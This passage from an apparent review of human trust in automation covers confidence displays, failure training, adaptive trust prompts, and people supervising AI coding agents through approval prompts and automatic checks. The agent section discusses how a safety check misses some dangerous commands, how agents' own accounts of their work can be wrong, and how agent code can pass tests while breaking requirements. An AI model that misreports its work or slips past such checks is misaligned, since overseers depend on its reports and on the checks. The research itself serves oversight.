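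The task left little room for improvement. In unaided practice, students chose correctly about 83% of the time, more often than the aid did. If they had accepted all the high-confidence advice and decided the other missions themselves, this would have risen to about 86.5%. Pilots who cannot easily sense how ice is affecting the aircraft may have much more to gain from a confidence display.

Operators can also give an aid's confidence too much weight. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss gave 41 students one second to search a radar image for a target, then showed them the aid's confidence that one was there. With clear images, the students reported a target in 34% of trials at 25% confidence and in 77% at 75% confidence. False alarms also rose, from 26% to 63% of trials without a target.

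Some of that increase was reasonable. At 75% confidence, a target was present three times out of four, so anyone unsure should have leaned towards reporting one. The effect of the aid's description is harder to justify. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was advanced and others that it was obsolete, although its advice was equally accurate for both groups. With poor images and 50% confidence, students who were told it was advanced reported a target in 66% of trials, compared with 53% for those who were told it was obsolete.

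*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* measured how well people used a display of the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. Participants gave their own probability estimates, which were scored by their squared difference from what happened. The most accurate version of the tool reduced this error by 41% compared with no support, but a version closer to current forecasts reduced it by only 7%. Participants would have been better calibrated if they had copied the tool's estimates.

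### Practice with a system that fails

A display can warn operators only about problems that the system detects, but training can prepare them for the others. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

Operators can make two kinds of error with an automated aid. In an omission error, they fail to notice a problem because the aid has not raised an alarm. In a commission error, they follow its wrong advice. Researchers call both automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

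In the first experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, some trainees received false diagnoses, while others only heard that the aid could fail. The trainees who had received false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system any more than the others when the aid raised no alarm. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports the companion experiment, in which the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults in training. The control group trained with a perfect aid. Both groups heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it.

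The 23 engineering students included in the results then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute before faults | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

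After the warned group had experienced one missed alarm, they did almost as well on the next as the group that had trained with missed alarms. They apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Operators of a spacecraft or a chemical plant are better off experiencing that first failure in training.

The training did not help with false diagnoses. Both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants followed the false one. Most of them had skipped some checks, but about one in five had looked at every relevant reading. Those participants needed help interpreting the readings, and telling them to check more often would not have provided it.

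Operators therefore seem to learn to distrust the function they have seen fail. This is sensible, but it means trainers would have to cover each important kind of failure, including some that nobody has yet seen in service. Bahner and colleagues tested people immediately after training, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last through months of trouble-free work. The trained group also checked about a third more often, which could be a burden for operators with other urgent tasks.

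Practice greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm, but it did not eliminate them, and it did not reduce commission errors. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That claim is too pessimistic if "prevent" means "reduce".

### Lee and See's design advice

Lee and See had already proposed a broader set of measures, beginning with the rule "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They called their guidance tentative, and the evidence is stronger for some measures than for others.

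One recommendation is to show operators the automation's past performance. A record gives operators the evidence they miss while a controller is switched off, and could correct a bad first impression. Lee and See cite research in which people who first found the automation unreliable still trusted and used it less after it improved. They also cite an experiment with a display that predicted aircraft movements. Pilots who knew the display was imperfect divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data.

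Operators may not trust an aid enough even after seeing it perform well. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people trained with an aid that was considerably more accurate than they were, but they trusted it only about as much as they trusted themselves, and underused it. A record comparing the aid's results with the operator's own might have helped more. Lee and See also want the record to show how performance varies with the situation, not just the average.

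Another recommendation is to show intermediate results that operators can understand, so they can see how the automation works and whether it has left something out. Designers could also simplify the automation's method. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes perform better in practice because operators would know when to rely on it, though they treat this as a question for research.

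Tatasciore and colleagues tested this kind of transparency in the same experiment as the confidence labels. The more transparent display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had included. The graph had no symbol for a factor the aid had overlooked. With this display, students accepted 91% of correct advice, up from 86%, and decided about a second faster. They reported slightly less workload and more trust.

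But they rejected wrong advice hardly more often (73% of the time, compared with 72%), even though the display now contained the evidence of the mistake. This is a serious limitation in a safety-critical system, because accepting a bad recommendation may do far more harm than rejecting a good one. The extra information seems to have made the advice more convincing without helping people find its errors.

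The wider research is more favourable. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly reduced errors on average. The reduction was less than half as large when the automation failed as in routine work, yet transparency raised trust more during failures. The extra trust could be appropriate if the explanations showed people that a failure was an exception, but transparency may also sometimes reassure them when they should be worried. Short also lists five studies in which transparency did not improve accuracy, including one by Pharmer and colleagues from 2025.

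Short's experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, gave a weak result for transparency. Participants decided whether to close a school because of snow, using an automated forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Some also saw the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, the forecast failed because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data agreed with it even when it was wrong. In the second, the forecast failed because the automation miscalculated, which the raw data could reveal.

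People generally trusted the forecast whether or not they saw the data. Short found only a trend for transparency to be more useful with the less reliable forecast. Reliability had a clearer effect. The more reliable forecast increased trust, use and accuracy, but people still used the 90% forecast less than they should have. An operator with a very accurate aid may gain little from examining its data and may perform worse by second-guessing it.

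Workload may also limit what a better display can achieve. According to Short, a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues found that trust predicted dependence on automation less well when workload was high. If so, a display that corrects operators' trust might change their behaviour less when they are busy. Lee and See advise matching the amount of information to the time available for the decision.

Lee and See also recommend stating what the automation is for and where its limits lie. The stated purpose gives new operators a basis for trust and lets them recognise situations the automation was not designed for. Most of the evidence they give for this is indirect. People who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it after seeing it make mistakes, whereas people who know about a fault beforehand may continue to rely on the automation. This suggests that telling operators about limits can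 reduce disuse, but it does not show that they will remember those limits in an emergency.

Lee and See recommend teaching operators how a system's reliability changes with the situation. They cite work by Masalonis (2000) in which such training made people's trust in air traffic control aids more appropriate. They also describe a 1996 experiment in which participants took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes and were then much better at detecting the automation's failures. The Berlin results support using failures in training, but trainers should be careful about how often they occur. A trainee who sees the aid fail twice in ten faults may expect the same failure rate from a system that fails once in ten thousand, unless the trainer explains that the failures are there to show what to look for.

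### Prompts triggered by the operator's choices

With both displays and training, operators have to notice for themselves when their trust no longer fits the situation. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to readjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates. In adaptive trust calibration, a computer monitors an operator's choices for signs of overtrust or mistrust and prompts the operator to reconsider.

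Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define these signs with four probabilities of success. P_auto is the automation's actual probability of success, and P_trust is the operator's estimate of it. P_man is the operator's own actual probability of success, and P̂_man is the operator's estimate of that.

Overtrust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

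Mistrust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

The computer cannot observe the operator's beliefs, so it infers them from behaviour. If the operator chooses automatic control, the computer assumes that P_trust is greater than P̂_man. It then needs only an estimate of whether the operator or the automation would actually do better.

Okamura and Yamada tested the part of this method that deals with overtrust in an online drone simulator. Participants looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints, and could inspect each one themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% in a storm, which began after the sixth checkpoint. Participants who inspected checkpoints themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

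The algorithm marked a choice as overtrust whenever a participant chose automatic inspection even though manual inspection was more accurate. It then gave a prompt if it had also marked at least one of the previous two choices. Four groups each received one type of prompt, which was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no prompts. The table gives results for 116 people.

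| Prompt | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without prompts, people hardly changed their behaviour in response to the thunder, poor visibility or reliability indicator. All the prompts increased manual inspection in the storm, and the written message had the largest effect. The group that received it also became better at distinguishing potholes from intact road than the group with no prompt. But the five groups showed no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy.

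The accuracy result may reflect the small number of inspections. If people are right 86% of the time by hand and the drone is right 50% of the time, the choices in the table should give about 58% accuracy with no prompt and 73% with the written message, which is close to the actual 60% and 72%. So the written message probably did improve accuracy, by getting people to do more of the work themselves.

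It is less clear whether the message changed participants' trust. Okamura and Yamada did not ask them about their trust, and participants may have treated the message as an instruction. Participants also had a reason to use the drone that was unrelated to trust: they had only 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada expected a manual inspection to take five seconds longer than an automatic one, and by their timings, inspecting all 22 by hand would have taken 550 seconds. Someone trying to finish on time could therefore trigger the overtrust prompt while knowing that the drone was inaccurate.

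Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting the formula for such preferences by multiplying P_man by a factor, which would be below 1 for someone who wants to save time. The system would still have to estimate that factor, along with the accuracy of both the person and the automation. In their experiment, they knew the automation's accuracy because they controlled the drone's reliability themselves. They also had to exclude 78 of the original 194 participants, most of whom had steered the drone away from the checkpoints, presumably because they struggled with the controls. The excluded participants might have responded differently to an extra message.

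A real system might not detect a drop in its own performance, and then it could not prompt anyone. If it does detect the drop, the designer has to decide whether a prompt is the best response.

### When more trust makes things worse

The drone figures also show why designers should not simply try to raise trust. In good weather, participants were right 81% of the time by hand and the drone was right 90% of the time, so using the drone raised the chance of a correct answer by 9 percentage points. In the storm, using it lowered the chance by 36 points. A display that made people use the drone more in all conditions would improve overall accuracy only if good weather were more than four times as common as storms.

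However, a display can easily raise trust without making a system's advice more accurate. Lee and See cite research in which more realistic images made people trust and rely more on automated cues, and in which pilots became more likely to follow advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A company that judges a new display by users' trust ratings could therefore mistake a dangerous change for an improvement.

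*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) recommends that experiments measure trust calibration rather than trust alone, along with when pilots intervene and how well they recover from errors. To do this, experimenters need to include trials in which the automation is wrong and count how often people catch the mistake. If they test a display only while the automation is working, people who trust the automation blindly will appear to use it correctly.

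## People who supervise AI agents

The decision aids in those experiments mostly gave one recommendation at a time, which a person could follow or ignore. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a whole task and can use tools such as a code editor or an email account. It may take many actions before it reports that it has finished. Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming.

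The user of a coding agent can have it wait for approval before each action, such as changing a file or running a command. Alternatively, the user can let the agent act without approval, watch it work and interrupt if something looks wrong. When the agent finishes, the user can check the result by reading or testing the code.

This is recognisably the supervisory cycle that Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984, and it raises some of Bainbridge's concerns. A user who generated everything with AI said, "my coding skills are getting rusty", in an interview for *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of coding agents (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026).

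Trust is harder to calibrate for an AI agent than for an industrial plant. A plant repeats the same process, so its operator can learn what normal running looks like. An agent may repair a web page in the morning and a database in the afternoon, and its success with the web page is weak evidence that it can repair the database.

An agent also writes its own account of its work, and that account can be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Asking an agent to check its own work may not help much. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar problem when they compared two positions that came from the same receiver.

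### How users approve and interrupt

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how people supervised agents in ordinary use in late 2025 and early 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, and on data from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, for which it could follow whole sessions.

The study defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. It used "autonomy" loosely, to mean how far an agent operates without human direction and oversight. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code by timing each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

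Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

Anthropic concluded that experienced users had shifted from approving each of the agent's actions to letting it work and stepping in when necessary. The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

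### Overtrust or a different way of monitoring?

The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest account of overtrust, that people stop supervising once they trust the agent. Automatic approval can also be sensible. Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

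However, many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 36%, they stepped in because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

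Users who approve each action can also correct the agent by refusing one. If the logs do not count refusals as interruptions, experienced users may be correcting the agent less often overall than new users. Suppose a new user sees two prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them, the average rate Anthropic later reported. In 100 turns, this user refuses 6 actions and interrupts 5 times, making 11 corrections, while an experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9 times makes 9.

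The experienced users were also unusual. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had little use for it would have stopped using it long before reaching that total. Anthropic also noted that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have changed a setting they found inconvenient.

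Anthropic described the change as "a steady accumulation of trust", but usage logs don't measure trust. They also don't show how many interruptions were needed, and Moray and Inagaki wanted that kind of standard before anyone was called complacent.

Records of code review are similarly ambiguous. *Waypoint* (2026) cites evidence that reviewers who repeatedly see changes written by agents approve more of them and comment on fewer individual lines. The reviewers may have become complacent, or the agents' code may have improved. Careful checking also takes a lot of time, accounting for 22.4% of session time in one study that *Waypoint* cites.

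### What approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of whether 1,053 paid testers would notice a bad action by an AI agent. The testers used the agent in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

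Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. The check blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human approval would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. A tester who also reviewed every command would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

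The testers also got worse during the session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People in the 1996 flight-simulator experiment were similarly more likely to miss a single failure if it came late. Habit or boredom could explain the decline without any rise in trust, and Anthropic reported no trust ratings.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. If only one action in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The tester study is better evidence because every tester saw a command that they should have refused.

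However, the testers might have read the prompts more carefully if their own projects had been at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check works. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation prompts make people tired and careless. But he noted that the check would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He doubted that any such check could stop an ordinary-looking command from fetching a malicious software package.

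When Anthropic introduced the check in March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the check by default, unless the user had already chosen another setting. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval if it cannot make progress. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The new default makes usage logs harder to interpret, because a session without approval prompts is no longer evidence that the user chose to turn them off.

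### Checking the finished work

People who skip approvals can still catch mistakes at the end, but only if they check the right things. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

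Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the experimenters had results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly all of them had done some checking.

| What happened to the defects that participants did not fix | Number |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required tests | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
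| Checked for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. A participant had to think of that test, and asking the agent to "check the code" did not replace it.

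Activity logs would have been a misleading guide to who was supervising well. When participants fixed a defect, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, presumably reading and thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Skill in the programming language predicted success, but experience with AI agents did not. This is reason to doubt that Anthropic's experienced users had become better at spotting errors merely by using the agent more.

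An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. The second figure comes from six people. The experiment measured confidence in the finished code rather than trust in the agent, and some participants said they had checked less because the tasks felt unimportant.

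Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Clinicians who took advice from AI

Medical studies have measured trust and reliance together. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from AI. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was right.

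They trusted wrong advice about 0.8 points less than correct advice, after adjustment for other factors. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680), although this includes some cases in which they did not answer in time.

People therefore did not reliably reject advice when they trusted it less, but they accepted wrong advice considerably less often than correct advice (50% compared with 84%). By a rough calculation, acceptance fell by 0.7 standard deviations, while trust fell by 0.4 in the study's adjusted model. Reliance may have fallen at least as much as trust and still been far too high. The trust score also included a question about how likely people were to act on the advice, so it partly measured intended reliance.

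Two experiments give more direct evidence that reliance can fall less than trust. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice and found only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), that deliberately introduced AI errors. After the errors, people's trust fell modestly and their reliance fell less. In another of the six, describing a decision as risky changed people's stated trust more than their use of the advice. Two experiments are too few to show how often this happens in safety-critical work.

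In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted the AI more relied on it more, but trust accounted for only 5.8% of the variance in how far they followed its advice.

### Air traffic control and process plants

Air traffic controllers and plant operators may not behave like programmers, who can usually test an agent's work before they release it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, but a controller cannot take back an instruction once an aircraft has followed it into the path of another.

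Controllers also have little experience of working with AI agents. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) state in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. Existing tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths. Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade two prototype agents in a simulator, using standards from the training of human controllers. One agent followed rules drawn from expert interviews, and the other searched for the best set of flight paths. Neither was a language model. The tests assess how well an agent controls traffic, not whether a person supervising it would notice a mistake.

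Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how people respond to mistakes, though with scripted automation rather than current AI. They had 204 students handle simulated air traffic with automation that dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. For the others, it highlighted possible conflicts and left the decision to them. When the automation missed a conflict, the first group took 12 seconds longer than the second to resolve it.

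The students also rated their trust from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student's trust was a point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict were 1.36 times as high. If trust simply made students complacent, those odds would have been lower. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict what the automation would do. But in the group's earlier experiment, students reacted more slowly when their trust rose, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Workload had a clearer effect in the new experiment, where a one-point rise divided the odds of resolving a missed conflict by 1.75.

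In interviews for *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, experienced air traffic controllers hesitated to accept an AI's solutions because they feared losing time, losing control and being "out of the loop". *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that UK controllers continually assess how far they can trust their colleagues, institutions and tools. Controllers with that habit may supervise an agent more carefully than paid software testers do, but interviews can't show whether they would keep it up through months of correct decisions by the agent.

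In industrial work, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chat tool based on a language model with an ordinary dashboard. Participants said how willing they would be to rely on each in later tasks, but the study did not test whether they accepted wrong advice.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recorded what operators did in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were split into four groups of 23 with increasing levels of support. Only the fourth group had an AI system to advise them. Their other tools were the same as the third group's, so comparing the two groups isolates the AI's effect. Amazu and colleagues found that some actions a plant's control system already logs could help predict whether an operator would respond correctly to an alarm.

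The operators also worked under time pressure, unlike someone whose coding agent is waiting for approval. In one scenario, the nitrogen supply to a methanol tank stopped while the pump kept running, and the tank pressure kept falling while the operator decided what to do.

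## What the cases share and how much trust explains

Operators of ships, trains, cars and aircraft have made errors for quite different reasons, even in accidents that investigators linked to the same research on complacency.

| Case | What the system could do | What operators believed | What they did | Evidence they had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty officers, 1995 | Hold the route, but only with a GPS signal | Probably that a GPS failure would be obvious | Plotted only GPS positions | Small letters on a screen, a second receiver and finally a missing buoy | Grounded 17 miles from where they thought they were |
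| Metro staff before the 2009 crash | Detect trains, except on a faulty circuit | That faulty circuits failed safely | Let alarms lapse and left a repair undone | About 8,000 alarms a week, mostly harmless | Nine deaths |
| Metro managers after the crash | Drive trains automatically, given sound track circuits | Unclear | Kept all trains on manual | Tests that found eight circuits in need of correction | More than 15 years of manual driving |
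| Uber's test operator, 2018 | Detect a pedestrian but not predict her path | Possibly that the car would cope or alert her | Looked at a phone | Two to four seconds in which to see the woman and react | One death |
| Autopilot drivers in frontal crashes | Steer and control speed under constant supervision | Unclear, though the regulator inferred that they expected too much | Mostly braked late or not at all | A hazard in view for at least 5 seconds in 59 of 109 crashes | 13 fatal crashes out of 211 |
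| F-16 pilots new to Auto GCAS | Prevent most ground collisions | That it might interfere | Some units switched it off | Early errors and mixed stories from colleagues | No protection while it was off |

The beliefs are the least certain part of the table. Researchers surveyed the F-16 pilots while they were using the system, but in the other cases the evidence about beliefs comes from what people did and what they said afterwards.

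### Separating trust from other causes

Overtrust contributed to an error only if an operator with better-calibrated trust would have acted differently with everything else unchanged. This was probably true of the Royal Majesty's officers, because doubts about the GPS would have given them a reason to plot positions from the second receiver. But the failure was also hidden from anyone who checked only GPS-dependent sources.

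On the Metro, the train operators also faced a hidden failure and had no independent instrument to check. The controllers had too many alarms and no clear procedure for responding to them, so believing every alarm would have achieved little. A better test existed, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it. Overload and poor organisation explain more here than the staff's attitudes do, although the staff also trusted the circuits to fail safely.

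The car crashes were different because the drivers could see the road for themselves, whatever the automation detected, and were not overloaded. Overtrust and boredom are both plausible reasons why they looked away.

The F-16 pilots are the clearest example of mistrust, since some units switched off a system that would probably have protected them. Metro's return to manual driving is a weaker example. It began as reasonable caution about the track circuits, and other safety problems then prolonged it.

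Poor organisation, such as missing training or weak supervision, played a part in all the accidents. However, investigators look for a company's faults after an accident, and they would probably find similar faults at companies that have never had one.

### Does "complacency" explain an error or rename it?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that terms such as complacency are "folk models", everyday ideas about the mind that researchers mistake for scientific explanations. They objected that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things researchers can measure, that no evidence can disprove them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to describe.

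Suppose an investigator says an officer missed a warning because he was complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the explanation is circular. It also cannot be disproved, because the investigator would call any officer who missed the warning complacent and any officer who noticed it vigilant. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus on how people perform and rely less on uncertain inferences about their states of mind.

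*The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) makes a similar criticism of a later model that links complacency to attention and to a loss of situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on). It recalls the psychologist John Flach's warning that such explanations are circular.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* (2008). They argued that many experiments support these three concepts, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that evidence can disprove claims about them. Researchers can measure the concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can model them on a computer.

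The reply is convincing about trust in experiments, where researchers can ask people how much they trust a system, predict who will miss its next failure, and be proved wrong. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, for example, students were more likely to resolve a missed conflict when their trust was above their own average, the opposite of what a simple theory of overtrust predicts.

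But showing that trust is measurable does not fully answer the criticism of complacency, Dekker and Hollnagel's main example. The experimental definition of complacency describes a real difference in performance, but explaining that difference requires separate evidence, such as the comparison with optimal checking that Moray and Inagaki wanted.

Dekker and Hollnagel are also right that people apply the idea of complacency too broadly, at least in accident reports. The NTSB applied the findings of the 1993 complacency experiment to a ship accident and a train accident. The gauges in the experiment showed every malfunction, but the ship's main displays did not show the failure, and the train operator could not see round a curve.

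Someone who records only an operator's behaviour may choose the wrong remedy. An operator who seldom looks at a gauge may trust the automation, be too busy to look, or not know that the gauge matters, and more training would help only some of these operators.

In 2014 Joost de Winter suggested defining such terms operationally, so that trust, for example, would mean whatever a particular questionnaire measures. *The danger of losing situation awareness* objects that such concepts need only be internally consistent, as in mathematics, and may not represent anything real. The objection is much weaker if the questionnaire predicts something that researchers measure separately, such as how people use automation.

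### How well trust predicts reliance

A review by Patton and Wickens found that people who trusted automation more did not, on average, rely on it much more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance from ten papers. Eight are negative, meaning that the more trusting people relied on the automation less.

Patton reports a weighted average of 0.15, but this matches the simple average of the listed figures. Weighting them by participant numbers gives about 0.16. Half of that weight comes from one paper, by Chien and colleagues, and without it the average falls to 0.10. By any of these figures, differences in trust account for less than 3% of the variation in reliance.

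The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from only six people in one of Muir and Moray's milk plant experiments, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a correlation of 0.45 among 72 students who steered simulated ships with an automated adviser, but this appears to be one of the 25 that Patton already counted.

Patton and Wickens also found that higher reliability increased trust about twice as much as it increased dependence. This finding comes from a separate analysis of experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Short cites three experiments for it, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

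Both findings can be true, because one compares people and the other compares systems. Four invented operators illustrate this. Trust is a rating out of 100, and use is the share of time the operator leaves the automation on.

| Operator | Trust, 70% reliable system | Trust, 90% reliable system | Use, 70% reliable system | Use, 90% reliable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 40% | 50% |
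| B | 40 | 60 | 60% | 70% |
| C | 60 | 80 | 40% | 50% |
| D | 60 | 80 | 60% | 70% |

With either system, C and D trust the automation more than A and B do, but on average they use it no more, so the correlation between trust and use across the four operators is zero. Yet the more reliable system raises everyone's trust by 20 points and their use by 10. A and C may use the automation less than B and D do because they are more confident in their own skill. Making the automation more reliable would increase its use, but hiring only people like C and D would not.

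*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) also suggests that trust depends more on the system than on the person using it. Features of the automation had an average correlation of 0.41 with trust, compared with 0.16 for characteristics of its users.

When trust and reliance rise together, people may be relying on the system more because they see that its advice works, not because they trust it more. Patton cites three studies in which trust statistically accounted for part of the link between reliability and dependence, but in a more recent experiment dependence apparently changed without a matching change in reported trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell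 from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust did not differ at any point.

Overtrust can be harmful even when trust correlates only weakly with overall reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust explained little of dermatologists' overall reliance on the AI, but that more trusting dermatologists were less likely to keep to their own correct judgement when the AI was wrong. In safety-critical work, a few such errors could matter more than the weak overall correlation.

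### A test with Army aviators

In the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's experiment, Ranes and colleagues tested whether trust predicted reliance among 17 experienced professional aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. They set the automation's reliability at 70% in two of the four trials and 90% in the other two.

The computer recorded whether the aviators switched the automation on themselves, whether they accepted a prompt to use it, and how long it stayed on. The prompts appeared when their performance on a task fell below a set level.

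Aviators who were readier to trust automation in general also gave this system higher trust ratings, so the study's two trust questionnaires were consistent. But neither questionnaire predicted any of the three behaviours. The type of task made a large difference to the first behaviour, switching on the automation. Aviators switched it on for tracking in 51 of 68 cases, but for system monitoring in only 24.

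Aviators' ratings of their own workload averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Longer use of the automation was also more strongly linked to switching it on themselves than to accepting a prompt.

When aviators used the automation 10% more, their task score was about one point higher on average. They did not report a lower workload, however, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that this was because the aviators kept monitoring the automation. The team tracked the aviators' eye movements, which could test that explanation, but left the data out of this analysis.

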